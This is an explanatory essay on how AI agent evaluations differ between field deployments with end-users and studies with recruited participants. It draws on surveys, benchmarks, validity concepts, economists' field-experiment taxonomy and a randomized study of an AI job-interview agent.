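# Field deployment and recruited-participant studies in evaluations of AI agents

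## What is being distinguished, and why it matters

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools or acting in an environment. Agents change travel bookings, write code, prepare insurance approvals and answer customers. Researchers often report that they "deployed" an agent or tested it "in the real world", but those phrases cover very different studies. In some, customers or employees relied on the agent for their own tasks, while in others a handful of people the researchers had recruited tried it for an hour.

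### One refund agent, two studies

Suppose an online shop builds an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, checks it against the shop's refund policy, and then pays the refund, refuses it or passes the case to an employee.

Researchers could pay twenty people to try a shop's customer service agent. Each person gets a card with an invented request and chats with the agent until the matter is settled. Because the researchers wrote the requests, they know the right outcome of each one and can count how often the agent reaches it. They can give all twenty people the same awkward case, such as a return one day outside the refund window, which the shop might see twice a year. They can also give half the group a different version of the agent, and ask everyone afterwards what confused them. But they cannot learn how the agent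 performs with the shop's customers. The participants haven't lost any money and have no reason to exaggerate damage to a product, and few will leave halfway through because they are paid to finish. The researchers also chose the mix of requests, which may not match what customers ask for.

Or the shop could put the agent on its website, and the researchers could analyse three months of conversations with customers who actually want refunds. These records contain requests that nobody would have invented, from people who lie, lose patience or pick up the phone instead. The researchers can report how many requests the agent settled, how many customers abandoned the chat and how many complained later. But they no longer have a set of correct outcomes to check the agent's work against. A customer who closes the window without replying may be satisfied or may have given up, and the log looks the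 same either way. If refunds got faster after the launch, the agent may be the cause, or the shop may have hired more staff. The evidence also comes from only one shop.

Published studies come quite close to the version with twenty paid people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) enrolled people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant chatted with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to complete four retail tasks, such as returning a delivered order, in a session expected to take 35 to 40 minutes. The tasks came from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, which counts a conversation as a success only if the shop's database ends in the one correct state and the agent has conveyed all the information the task calls for. The researchers reviewed 45 failed conversations by hand and attributed 62.2% of the failures to the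 participant alone, citing ambiguity, misunderstandings and partial compliance, and 24.5% to the agent alone. Some of the participants' failures can probably happen only in a study, because real customers have no task instructions to misread.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 retail and airline tasks in τ-bench with 451 people from Prolific, an online marketplace for paid study participants. Each person played the customer described in the task. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures to be successes, which shows that an answer key has limits too. Zhou and colleagues call the participants "real users". In context, "real" means human, because τ-bench normally has a language model play the customer. Yet they acknowledge in their discussion of the paper's limits that real users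 differ in "language, background, expertise, patience, and willingness to correct a system".

### The terms

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) builds on a proposal to place systems on a spectrum with five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the system to work "with little to no human oversight". Taken literally, that would exclude many of the systems companies run. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use and found that 68% take at most ten steps before a human intervenes. The broad definition in the opening sentence includes such systems. The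 choice of definition matters little here, because the difference between a customer and a paid tester is the same however autonomous the agent is.

An evaluation is any systematic assessment of a system's capabilities, performance, vulnerabilities or possible effects. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that evaluations can be done before or after deployment. A benchmark is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, and it needs no human participants. In the ordinary form of τ-bench, for example, two language models talk to each other and a program checks the result.

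In a user study, recruited participants use a system, usually on assigned tasks and for a short time. They use it because researchers enrolled them, with or without pay. In a field deployment, the system operates in its intended setting and is used by end-users, people who want or need its output whether or not a study is running.

Whether someone is an end-user or a recruited participant depends on why they are using the agent, not on who they are. If researchers invite the shop's own customers to try the refund agent on invented requests, those customers are recruited participants, because they do not need the refund. They may well resemble the end-users more than strangers from Prolific would, which is a good reason to invite them. End-users can also be employees, such as support staff who use the agent to prepare the shop's refund decisions. Agents for employees are common. In the survey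 by Pan and colleagues, 52% of the deployed agents primarily served a company's own employees, 40% served external customers, and the rest served other software.

### Three kinds of validity

Researchers have an older term, internal validity, for the extent to which a conclusion is right about the people and conditions in the study. For a claim about cause and effect, it depends on whether the researchers ruled out other explanations. The study with twenty paid people can have high internal validity. If the researchers randomly assign people to two versions of the refund agent, a difference in success is hard to explain by anything except the version or chance, though with ten people in each group, chance alone could produce a large difference. The study of the live website has weaker internal validity unless the shop also randomises, because other factors, such as the two extra employees,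 could explain a difference.

External validity is the extent to which a finding holds for people, settings and times other than those studied. The *Checklist for the qualitative evaluation of clinical studies*, written for medical research, notes that studies commonly fail to describe the population and setting for which they claim to be valid, which leaves readers nothing to compare the sample against. Results can depend heavily on who takes part. The agent that Seshadri and colleagues tested completed 50.6% of its tasks with American participants who spoke Standard American English, but 39.4% with participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. A study of only the first group would have reported a rate that was accurate for its sample but too high for the second group.

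The same experiment shows how results can change when people replace a simulation. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by how often the agent succeeded when a language model played the customer. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. So the simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on some moderately difficult ones. Replacing paid participants with customers who have money at stake would probably change the results too, but neither this study nor the one by Zhou and colleagues measured that effect.

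Writers on AI agents also apply the terms internal and external validity to benchmarks, in a somewhat broader sense. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) treats internal validity as whether a score reflects the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. For instance, a tight limit on the amount of text an agent may process can end its attempt early, so that the low score reflects the limit instead. The paper treats external validity as whether the ability carries over to the intended deployment.

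Most people now use "ecological validity" to mean how closely the setting, tasks and behaviour in a study resemble those of everyday life. A live refund chat has much more of it than an invented request on a card. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) applies the idea to agent benchmarks, whose tasks, simulated users, tools and permissions may not match those of any particular product. Evaluators therefore have to establish ecological validity for the product in question rather than assume it.

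The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the term "ecological validity" in the mid-twentieth century, used it much more narrowly, to mean the correlation between a cue that a person can perceive and the thing in the world that the cue indicates. *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* uses the example of guessing a stranger's age, where the ecological validity of grey hair is how strongly it correlates with actual age. Ecological validity in this sense is a property of the cue and has nothing to do with whether an experiment is lifelike.

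Brunswik used the term "representative design" for the requirement that researchers sample situations and tasks as carefully as they sample people. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, gives the rule behind it, that one may generalise only to the circumstances one has sampled. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, describe how later psychologists conflated representative design with ecological validity. They complain that researchers now use "ecological validity" to dismiss experiments without defining the term, and advise naming the specific context of interest instead.

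That advice suits agent evaluations. "The participants had no money at stake and the researchers wrote the requests" is more useful to a reader than "the study lacked ecological validity". It also suggests a repair, since the researchers could fill the cards with requests drawn at random from the shop's past cases. This would fix the mix of tasks, but the people and the stakes would not change.

A real setting does not guarantee external validity. Three months of real refund chats at a kettle shop may still be a poor guide to how the same agent would perform at an airline.

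### Who depends on the distinction

A reader of a single paper usually first encounters the problem in the abstract. The sentence "We evaluated the agent with real users" could describe either of the refund studies, and the reader can tell which only from the methods section.

Literature reviewers have to make that decision for every paper they include, and because deployment studies are scarce, a few mistakes can change their totals substantially. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026), a review of AI agents for social good, counted 11 papers with a user study and 5 with a field study. Moving three papers from the first group to the second would raise the number of field studies from 5 to 8.

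Buyers want to know whether an agent will work for their own staff or customers. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. It also acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. A shop choosing a refund agent based on a 90% success rate needs to know whether that rate comes from use by real customers or paid testers.

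Regulators have a similar need with more at stake. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, report on a workshop of more than 40 experts at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. They argue that benchmarks cannot substitute for assessment in context, and that certification of agents will lack a firm basis until benchmark results reliably predict behaviour in deployment. Their examples of field testing are controlled pilots, red-teaming exercises (in which people deliberately try to make a system fail) and monitored trials with real users. These would give a regulator quite different evidence, partly because most people red-teaming the refund agent would not have a real customer's need for a refund.

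### Three questions to ask of a paper

A label such as "real-world evaluation" combines three separate questions: whether the system was in field deployment, whether the people in the study were its end-users, and whether the researchers measured the reported results on those people's use of the system. For the refund agent, the answers can combine in several ways.

| What the paper describes | System deployed? | People its end-users? | Results measured on their use? |
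|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty paid people try a prototype on invented requests | Yes to none: not deployed | No | No |
| The shop runs the agent for customers, but the study has twenty paid people try it on invented requests | Yes | No | No |
| The shop runs the agent and the paper describes its customers' use, but the success rate comes from replaying 500 old requests | Yes | Yes | No |
| The shop runs the agent and the success rate comes from its customers' own conversations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

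The two middle rows cause the most confusion because a paper can mislead readers without stating anything false. In the second row, the authors can truthfully write that the agent is deployed and that they tested it with people, and a hurried reader will assume that those people were customers. In the third row, the paper might mention 4,000 customers in one paragraph and a 94% success rate in the next. That rate was measured on the old requests, so it doesn't reflect whether customers gave up or had to rephrase a complaint repeatedly before the agent understood it.

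A study can have results from customers' own use only if the shop has put the agent into operation, because customers can't use it for their own refunds until then. But knowing that the agent is in operation isn't enough to infer who took part in a particular study or where its numbers came from.

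## When an AI agent counts as deployed

Deployment is a property of the system, not of any study that evaluates it, so testing a prototype with a thousand volunteers does not make it deployed.

The fact has to concern the right system, though, and an agent is more than its language model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of agent research, defines the system under study as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, and H is the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. E is the environment in which the agent acts, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Changing the harness alone can change the results. The retail agent that Seshadri and colleagues tested ran on GPT-4o, a deployed model that OpenAI had long offered to the public, but the agent itself was not deployed because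 its shop existed only inside a benchmark. The version matters too. If the kettle shop runs last spring's refund agent while researchers test its successor, only the old version is deployed.

### Released, available, in use, relied on

People call an agent "deployed" in at least four situations. An agent is released once its maker has published the code, opened the website or installed it for staff. It is available to someone if they could use it today. It is in use when people give it tasks. People rely on it when they have arranged their work around it, so that something would go wrong or work would pile up if it stopped.

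An agent can be released without being available to many people. *Beyond Release* (2025) makes the same distinction, using the term "accessible" for "available", and points out that many of the groups affected by a fully open system may still be unable to use it. For example, few people can run an agent that needs a rack of expensive processors, even if anyone may download it.

Far fewer people may use an agent than have access to it, even when the product is famous. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks such as building a financial model or buying ingredients for a dinner party. According to The Information, it peaked at four million paying weekly users around the launch and fell below one million a few months later. OpenAI still offered the agent at that point. The four million users at the peak were about 11% of ChatGPT's paying weekly users, but only about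 0.6% of the 680 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

User counts are weaker evidence of reliance, because a weekly total counts someone who opened an agent once the same as a programmer who gives it work every morning. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, passed five million weekly users at the end of May 2026 and reached roughly eight million by mid-July. The Next Web (2026) cautions that OpenAI's headline figure, which combines two agent products, is the company's own estimate of weekly users and does not count paying customers or agents run.

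An AI agent counts as deployed in the field once end-users are using it in its intended setting. A weaker test would include systems that have no users to study. Requiring that users rely on the agent would be too strict, and it is hard to say when reliance begins. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) observes that a model inside a company may pass gradually from experiment to operational reliance, with no clear moment of deployment. It mentions duration of use, volume, integration with other systems and reliance on outputs as measures for which a law could set thresholds. Papers could report these measures, since "Support staff have used the agent for five months and it drafts 40% of their replies" is much more informative than "deployed".

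Some conference organisers have used duration as a practical substitute. The 2018 rules for the applied AI conference run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) required an application to have been in production use long enough to collect and report meaningful experience, typically at least three months. Its users had to be the final end-users rather than its creators. For the 2027 conference, AAAI (2026) asks for production use by end-users and meaningful performance data, but sets no minimum period.

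### How a survey of practitioners drew the line

The survey by Pan and colleagues has the most detailed set of status categories for agents. They asked each respondent to choose one system and pick the category that best described it.

| Status | Meaning, in brief | Counted as "deployed"? |
|---|---|---|
| Active production | Target end-users use it in a live operational environment | Yes |
| Pilot or limited deployment | A controlled group or environment has it, for evaluation, phased rollout or safety | Yes |
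| Enterprise-grade development | A team is building, testing or integrating it, before any pilot | No |
| Prototype | A working early version that may grow into a production system | No |
| Retired or sunset | Its owners have shut down, cancelled or replaced it | No |
| Research or education artifact | An experiment or demonstration never meant for production | No |
| Unknown | The status is unclear, or the respondent did not understand the question | No |

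Only the description of active production mentions end-users. A pilot's "controlled group" might be ten support employees who use the agent on their own cases, or ten people the team recruited to test it. The retired category also covers both an agent that served customers for two years and a cancelled prototype. A paper about the first still describes a field deployment, even though the deployment has ended.

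Pan and colleagues use "deployed agents" for production and pilot systems together. They received 306 valid responses between late July and late October 2025, through agent-building events, an online course and social media, and kept 86 for their main analysis. It would be easy to conclude that 28% of the agents were deployed, but that would be a mistake. All questions were optional, and only 111 respondents gave a deployment stage. Of those, 82% said production or pilot. (The figures don't quite fit together, since 82% of 111 is 91, not 86.)

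The 82% isn't an adoption rate either, because respondents who worked on several systems could choose the one they knew best or the one closest to production with the most users. That instruction is sensible for a study of deployed systems, but it raises the share. Respondents also classified their own systems.

Alongside the survey, the researchers interviewed teams behind 20 systems for 30 to 90 minutes each. They describe all 20 as verified deployments serving real users, 14 in production and 6 in pilot. About half of the deployed agents in the survey mainly served employees (based on 67 answers), but only 5 of the 20 systems in the interviews served internal users, and the other 15 served other companies. Interviewed teams said that they often deploy internally first, because mistakes do less harm there and people are available to catch them. So an agent whose only users are employees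 may be a finished internal tool, or it may later be released to customers.

Even fewer respondents, 35, said how many users their systems had. About 15 of them reported hundreds of users a day, and 9 reported between tens of thousands and more than a million. Pan and colleagues write that the deployed systems "are not small pilots", which is clearly true of these nine but much less clear for the systems whose builders skipped the question. The possible answers included zero, so a respondent could list a system as in production and also report that nobody used it on an average day.

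Other questions drew similarly few answers, with 69 on the deployed agents' fields of application, 53 on acceptable delay and 29 on the main challenges. The 38% of respondents who ranked core technical performance as their greatest challenge were therefore 11 people. The 29 were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to somewhat over half.

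### What merging pilots with production does

There is a good case for counting pilots as deployments in a study of how engineers get agents out of the laboratory. Builders of working agents are hard to reach and often can't talk about their systems, and a team running a pilot has already dealt with permissions, company data and impatient users.

The results can be misread as describing only production systems, partly because the abstract by Pan and colleagues says "production agents" where the figures cover both production systems and pilots. For example, they report that 68% of agents stop for a human within ten steps. If 30% of the surveyed systems were pilots, as in the interviews, and 90% of those pilots stopped within ten steps, the share among production systems would be (68 − 27) / 0.7, or about 59%. If only half of the pilots did, it would be about 76%. Either could be true, since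 a team may restrict a pilot closely or use it to find out how much freedom the agent can handle.

For human evaluation, I would expect the bias to run in one direction.

Teams run pilots to evaluate agents, so people naturally read the output. The finding that builders of 74% of deployed agents rely on human evaluation may therefore overstate how common the practice is in mature systems. Across all responses, including those for prototypes and research systems, the researchers found that agents could take more steps before a human stepped in than deployed agents could. This suggests teams tighten control as agents approach deployment, but the comparison doesn't distinguish pilots from production systems.

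Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Combining production and pilot systems does little harm for that purpose, but any percentages quoted should still be labeled "in production or pilot".

AAAI puts papers on production systems in its track for deployed applications and papers on pilot-stage work in its track for emerging applications. Papers in the emerging track must show a clear path to full deployment. The same customer-service pilot would therefore count as deployed in the survey but as not yet fully deployed at AAAI.

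### An index of released products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), whose subtitle refers to "deployed agentic AI systems", uses "deployed" for a different population. It documents 30 systems selected from 95 candidates. To qualify as agentic, a system had to work with limited oversight, pursue complex goals, act on its environment and handle a range of tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills and general in purpose.

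Finally, each agent had to meet at least one of three criteria for impact: the product had at least 10,000 searches (or 20,000 GitHub stars, which are bookmarks for open-source projects), its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or its developer belonged to one of several recognised groups of AI companies. None of these criteria measures use, so a billion-dollar company's agent could qualify without any regular users. Staufer and colleagues call the products "widely used", which is probably true of most of them.

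The rule on public availability excludes company-internal products and limited pre-releases, so it would rule out many of the employee-facing agents in Pan and colleagues' survey. The index would also exclude others because they do one specialised job, such as preparing insurance claims. The index is the right source for what the public can buy and the survey for what companies run, but their percentages describe different sets of agents.

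Thirteen of the 30 entries are platforms on which businesses build their own agents. For these, the entry describes the most capable version that a customer could readily configure. A customer may have switched off many of those features, so the agent in use may differ from the one in the entry.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence with developers, and ran no experiments on the agents. They found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 agents. A product can evidently reach the market with little public evidence of how well it works, which is why Zhu and Cai insist that availability shows that an interface was deployed, "not that it was reliable". Zhu and Cai sort sources by the claims each can support.

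| Source | What it can best support | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed benchmark or systems paper | Performance and failures on the published task and set-up | Live permissions, changing interfaces, incidents over time |
| Peer-reviewed physical experiment | Feasibility and behaviour in the apparatus described | Scale, long unattended operation, rare hazards |
| Preprint or institutional report | An early account of a design, with provisional results | Peer review, independent replication, unfavourable results |
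| Open technical specification | Roles, messages and security requirements | Adoption, quality of implementation, reliability |
| Company preview, system card or product record | Existence, stated design, the company's own tests, disclosed failures | Independent replication, complete denominators, durability |

Most of the index relies on sources in the last row, which are good evidence that a product exists and has certain controls. For claims about success, the most important gap is "Complete denominators", because a company can describe fifty tasks that its agent completed without saying how many it attempted. The table has no separate row for a study of end-users' own use, although such a study could fill several of the gaps in the right-hand column.

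Zhu and Cai also distinguish capability from reliable success. Completing a task once shows that an agent can do it, but not how often it will succeed. Suppose the refund agent handles a certain kind of claim correctly 80% of the time. If the attempts are independent, it will get five in a row right only 33% of the time. If a shop put this agent on its website, it would still be as fully deployed as an agent that never failed.

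### Hard cases

Some agents have been released but have no users. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines registrations under ERC-8004, a standard for listing AI agents on blockchains. It classes 49.5% of the registrations as empty placeholders, many of them unreachable. Another 47.0% are complete and reachable but rarely revisited after registration, so these agents are released and available but not in field deployment. Only 0.9% belong to the engaged core that the paper calls genuine. A reviewer who counted every registration as a deployed agent could therefore overcount by a factor of about a hundred.

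An agent can count as deployed however few users it has. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that Claude, Codex, Cursor and Copilot account for more than 80% of coding agent adoption, while OpenHands and Jules have comparatively little. A programmer who uses OpenHands to fix a real bug is still an end-user, although a result from twelve users deserves less weight than one from twelve thousand.

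It is harder to decide whether an open-source agent is deployed, because the people who write the code may never run it for anyone. It helps to classify each installation rather than the code. If a hospital installs a published agent and its clerks use it to book appointments, that installation is in field deployment, but a copy that sits unused on a student's laptop is not. The two copies may also have different models, tools and permissions, which would make them different systems in Zhu and Cai's terms, so the hospital's success rate may not carry over to another site.

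Developers often know only how many times people or machines have downloaded their code. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracks downloads of 177,436 tools that agents can use to read from or act on other software. Software development tools make up 67% of the total but 90% of the downloads, so counting published tools understates that category's share of downloads. Downloads are only a proxy for use, because an automated process may fetch the same package every night, and a company may download it once and serve thousands of employees. A paper that reports 50,000 downloads has shown interest in the code, but it must also describe at least one installation to show a field deployment.

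Developers choose whether to call an agent a "research preview", and the label doesn't determine whether the agent is deployed. A preview is in field deployment if anyone can sign up and people use it for their own purposes, such as planning a holiday, even if the developer attaches warnings. Inviting forty people to try set tasks and report faults doesn't count as field deployment. Many previews include both groups, so authors need to state whose use they are describing.

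SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most powerful AI models, similarly defines deployment partly by the purpose of access. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count, according to the text in AGORA (2025), an online archive of AI legislation. The definition requires only availability, so a model that nobody uses can count as deployed under the law without being in field deployment.

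The same definition leaves out a tool that only its maker's staff use, since they are not third parties. Lawmakers dealt with such use separately, by requiring large developers to review their risk assessments before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper found nearly identical provisions in New York's RAISE Act and point out that neither law defines "extensively". (European law has its own term, "putting into service", which can cover a provider's own use.)

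An agent used only by its developer's staff can still count as deployed for research purposes. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it, and distinguish it from development, in which the tool is not yet operational. Internal deployment can be a stage before wider release or a permanent arrangement. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. To show that this was field deployment, OpenAI would have to show that employees used GPT-4 for their own work during those months, not just that it was available to them.

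Engineers who build a coding agent and use it every day to write other software are end-users, but AAAI's 2018 rule would still have excluded them. The rule had some justification, because these engineers know which requests the agent handles badly and can quickly repair it when it fails. Other staff, such as accountants, have neither advantage. A paper on an internal tool should therefore state how many of its users come from outside the team that built it, and report those users' results separately.

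## How end-users differ from recruited participants

End-users and recruited participants differ in their situation: how they came to the agent, whose task they bring to it, whether the result takes effect, whether anyone pays them to take part, whether they know about a study, and whether they can stop or use something else. They may be alike in age, income and patience with chat windows, and the same person can be an end-user one day and a recruited participant another.

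### Six attributes of a user's situation

People become end-users of a shop's refund agent because they want a refund, for a cracked kettle for example, or because the shop has installed the agent on their work computers. Recruited participants come through an advertisement, an email or a marketplace such as Prolific. End-users don't necessarily have more choice than participants, since employees often have no say in the software they use and everyone in an ordinary user study has agreed to join it.

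List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, treats agreeing to take part in a study as an economic decision. People join if what they expect to gain from the study, plus any payment and minus the time and trouble, is worth at least as much to them as what they would otherwise be doing. The sample therefore over-represents people who expect to benefit and people with time to spare. A customer seeking a refund doesn't make this decision, since nobody has invited her to join a study.

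The most important difference is whose task it is, since an end-user by definition wants or needs the agent's output. A useful check is whether the person would have had the task that day without the study. Even familiar work can fail this check. *A taxonomy of AI experiments* (Alekseev and Strobel, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had access to OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers set tasks that were typical of the firm's work and that the consultants were good at, but no client was waiting for the answers.

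An end-user's result normally takes effect. For example, a shop pays a customer's refund, or refuses it and leaves the customer out of pocket. Recruited professionals can work on real material without their decisions taking effect. Alekseev and Strobel give the example of a large US hospital where resident physicians and medical students read patient charts and decided whether to discharge the patient, in some cases with a computer's recommendation. The charts came from the hospital's own database, but the decisions did not affect whether any patient went home. The physicians and students earned a bonus for correct decisions, so a mistake could only cost them money.

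Whether payment makes someone a recruited participant depends on what the payment is for. Support staff who use an agent at work would earn their wages without any study, so the wages don't make them recruited participants. A fee for showing up is different, because it can attract people who have no use for the agent. Freelancers are harder to classify. In another experiment that Alekseev and Strobel discuss, researchers hired freelance recruiters through an online platform to screen job applications with the help of an algorithm. The recruiters screen applications for a living, and the money was ordinary pay to them, but their client was a research team and the applications were simplified.

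End-users can know that they are talking to an AI without knowing that they are in a study. One Chinese financial company had a chatbot make sales calls to customers who were eligible to extend their loans. When the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot, sales fell by about 80%. Customers could hear that disclosure without learning that researchers were comparing the calls.

A model by List describes how people behave differently when they know they are being studied. A person picks the action with the highest value of (1 − ψ)π + ψM, where π is the action's practical payoff, such as money or convenience, and M is its moral or social payoff, such as looking honest. The weight ψ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when people know that researchers are watching them. Suppose a customer could get a refund by claiming that a scratched kettle is broken. Lying would raise π but lower M, so under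 this model she is more likely to tell the truth in a study than at home.

End-users, like recruited participants, can know they are being studied. A shop might tell its support staff that it will evaluate the refund agent for three months. The staff might then use the agent more carefully, but they are still end-users because they are using it for their own cases.

Freedom to stop or use something else is the least reliable way to tell end-users from recruited participants. A customer can usually close the chat and phone the shop, but a support worker may be required to use the agent. Recruited participants can generally withdraw (though they may lose their fee), but they can seldom make a phone call instead without spoiling the study. This freedom still matters when interpreting results, because a 95% completion rate is impressive if people had an easy alternative and much less so if they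 had none.

### Harrison and List's taxonomy

Economists faced a similar problem when they began to take experiments out of university laboratories. Harrison and List (2004), in *Field experiments*, proposed six factors for judging how much of the field an experiment contains:

- the subject pool, meaning who takes part
- the information that subjects bring to the task
- the commodity, meaning the thing they buy, sell, give or receive
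- the task or trading rules
- the stakes
- the environment in which subjects act

In a study of the refund agent, the information would include the customer's memory of how the parcel looked when it arrived, which a card with an invented request cannot supply. The commodity would be the refund. *Types of experiments*, an online guide to trial design, explains why the stakes and the environment belong on the list. The size of the stakes can decide whether people engage with a task, and an unfamiliar setting may lead them to play a role.

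Harrison and List used these factors to describe four types of experiment. List has since reduced the differences between them to three: whether the people come from the group the researchers want to learn about, whether the environment is natural or constructed, and whether the people know that researchers are studying them.

| Type | People | Task and stakes | Aware of the study? | What it could look like for the refund agent |
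|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional laboratory experiment | Whoever is convenient, typically students | Constructed | Yes | Students pursue invented refund requests for tokens |
| Artefactual field experiment | The group of interest | Constructed | Yes | The shop's customers pursue the same invented requests |
| Framed field experiment | The group of interest | Natural | Yes | Customers who have agreed to join a study bring their own refund claims |
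| Natural field experiment | The group of interest | Natural | No | The website gives each customer one of two versions at random and tells nobody |

In all four types, researchers control who gets which treatment. An analysis of three months of the shop's chat logs, with no random assignment, is therefore not a natural field experiment, even though the logs come from real customers.

Each step in the table changes a different number of the six attributes. Going from a laboratory experiment to an artefactual one replaces students with customers but changes none of the attributes, because the customers are still invited and work on someone else's task. The step to a framed experiment changes whose task it is and whether the result takes effect. The step to a natural experiment changes whether people know they are being studied. It also determines how they came to the system and whether they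 were paid to take part, since researchers can't enrol or pay people for a study without telling them about it.

The people in a framed field experiment can therefore be either end-users or recruited participants. A customer who was already going to claim a refund and agrees to let researchers watch is an end-user. Someone whom the researchers gave an agent that she would not otherwise have used is a recruited participant, even if she tries it on a genuine refund. Everyone in a natural field experiment on a deployed agent is an end-user, but end-users can also be in other kinds of experiment or in none.

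"Framed" is also the vaguest of the four terms. A chapter of an online methods course, also called *Field experiments*, takes an example from the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green. Researchers asked 69 congressional staffers to make simulated scheduling decisions, to see whether they favored groups connected with a political action committee. Gerber and Green count this as framed because the task was realistic. It looks artefactual under List's description, which requires real stakes, because nobody got a meeting. A reader who sees "framed field experiment" in a paper on agents should therefore check whether the results took effect or the task was only realistic.

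List also expresses the taxonomy as arithmetic. Suppose researchers want to know how much a new version of the refund agent raises the share of customers who get a correct decision. Call the true average effect, for customers who are using the website as usual and know of no study, τ°. The estimate from a laboratory experiment, τ_lab, differs from it by four gaps:

τ_lab − τ° = Δ_population + Δ_environment + Δ_awareness + Δ_participation

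The population gap arises from studying students instead of customers, and the environment gap from using invented requests instead of real ones. The awareness gap comes from the larger ψ, and the participation gap from counting only people who agreed to join. An artefactual experiment removes the population gap, and a framed one also removes the environment gap. List writes that each step removes one gap, but under his equations the final step removes both the awareness and participation gaps, because people can't decline a study they don't know about.

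The gaps can be positive or negative and may partly cancel, so a laboratory estimate with all four could by chance be closer to τ° than a framed estimate with two. List's framework also does not cover external validity. In his example, a retailer experiments on its customers in Atlanta in 2026, and a policymaker wants to apply the result to Phoenix in 2030.

### Four studies that speak of the field

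#### Job applicants and a voice agent

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants by phone for PSG Global Solutions, which recruits entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications for the jobs in the study, of which 67,056 were eligible. The study randomly assigned each eligible application to a human interviewer, the AI agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then decided whether to make an offer, based on the interview and the applicant's score on a standardised test. Of the applications assigned to the AI agent, 9.73% led to an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human, a relative increase of 12%. The 2026 version of the paper also reports that the people hired after AI interviews were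 no less productive.

The applicants had applied for real jobs, so the task was their own. More than half had found the jobs through online postings. The experiment included all applications for those postings, so the sample did not depend on who was willing to help researchers.

Both the recruiters and the applicants count as the agent's end-users, though this is less obvious for the applicants. The recruiters wanted the agent's direct output, a recorded interview, while the applicants wanted a job. The applicants still count because they needed an interview to be considered, and would have needed one without the study.

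Jabarian and Henkel call their study a natural field experiment, which by List's definition means that the applicants did not know they were in a study. However, the agent told them at the start of the call that it was an AI and explained that a human would make the decision.

That label describes the applicants' situation, but recruiters make the job offers. The recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted. They had also conducted the human interviews they reviewed, but had taken no part in the AI ones. Some of the 12% could come from that difference rather than from the AI's skill as an interviewer.

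Applicants could refuse to talk to the agent, though this might hurt their chances of being hired. Jabarian and Henkel report that 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical difficulties in another 7% of cases. The comparison of job offers includes all applications in the groups they were randomly assigned to, so it still counts applicants who hung up. When the company offered a choice, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who picked a human. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, letting applicants choose their interviewer also changes who gets hired, helping highly skilled applicants and disadvantaging less experienced ones.

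The study's finding that applicants rated AI and human interviews about equally on most measures comes from a survey that only some applicants answered. The company invited 19,200 applicants to take it, and 2,764 (14%) did. A random subset of those invited received a longer version, with $2 for completing it. The finding on job offers does not depend on who answered the survey.

The study's abstract mentions 70,000 applicants, but *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, points out that the main comparison uses the 53,660 applications that went directly to an AI or human interviewer. About 8% of applicants applied more than once, so applications outnumber people. Jabarian and Henkel's preregistration, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), states that the company chose the proportion assigned to each group and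 ran the random assignment, using code the researchers had helped to write. About 60% of eligible applications went to the AI. The researchers had less control than List's definition suggests, but the assignment was still random, which is enough for the comparison.

#### Customer-support staff and an assistant

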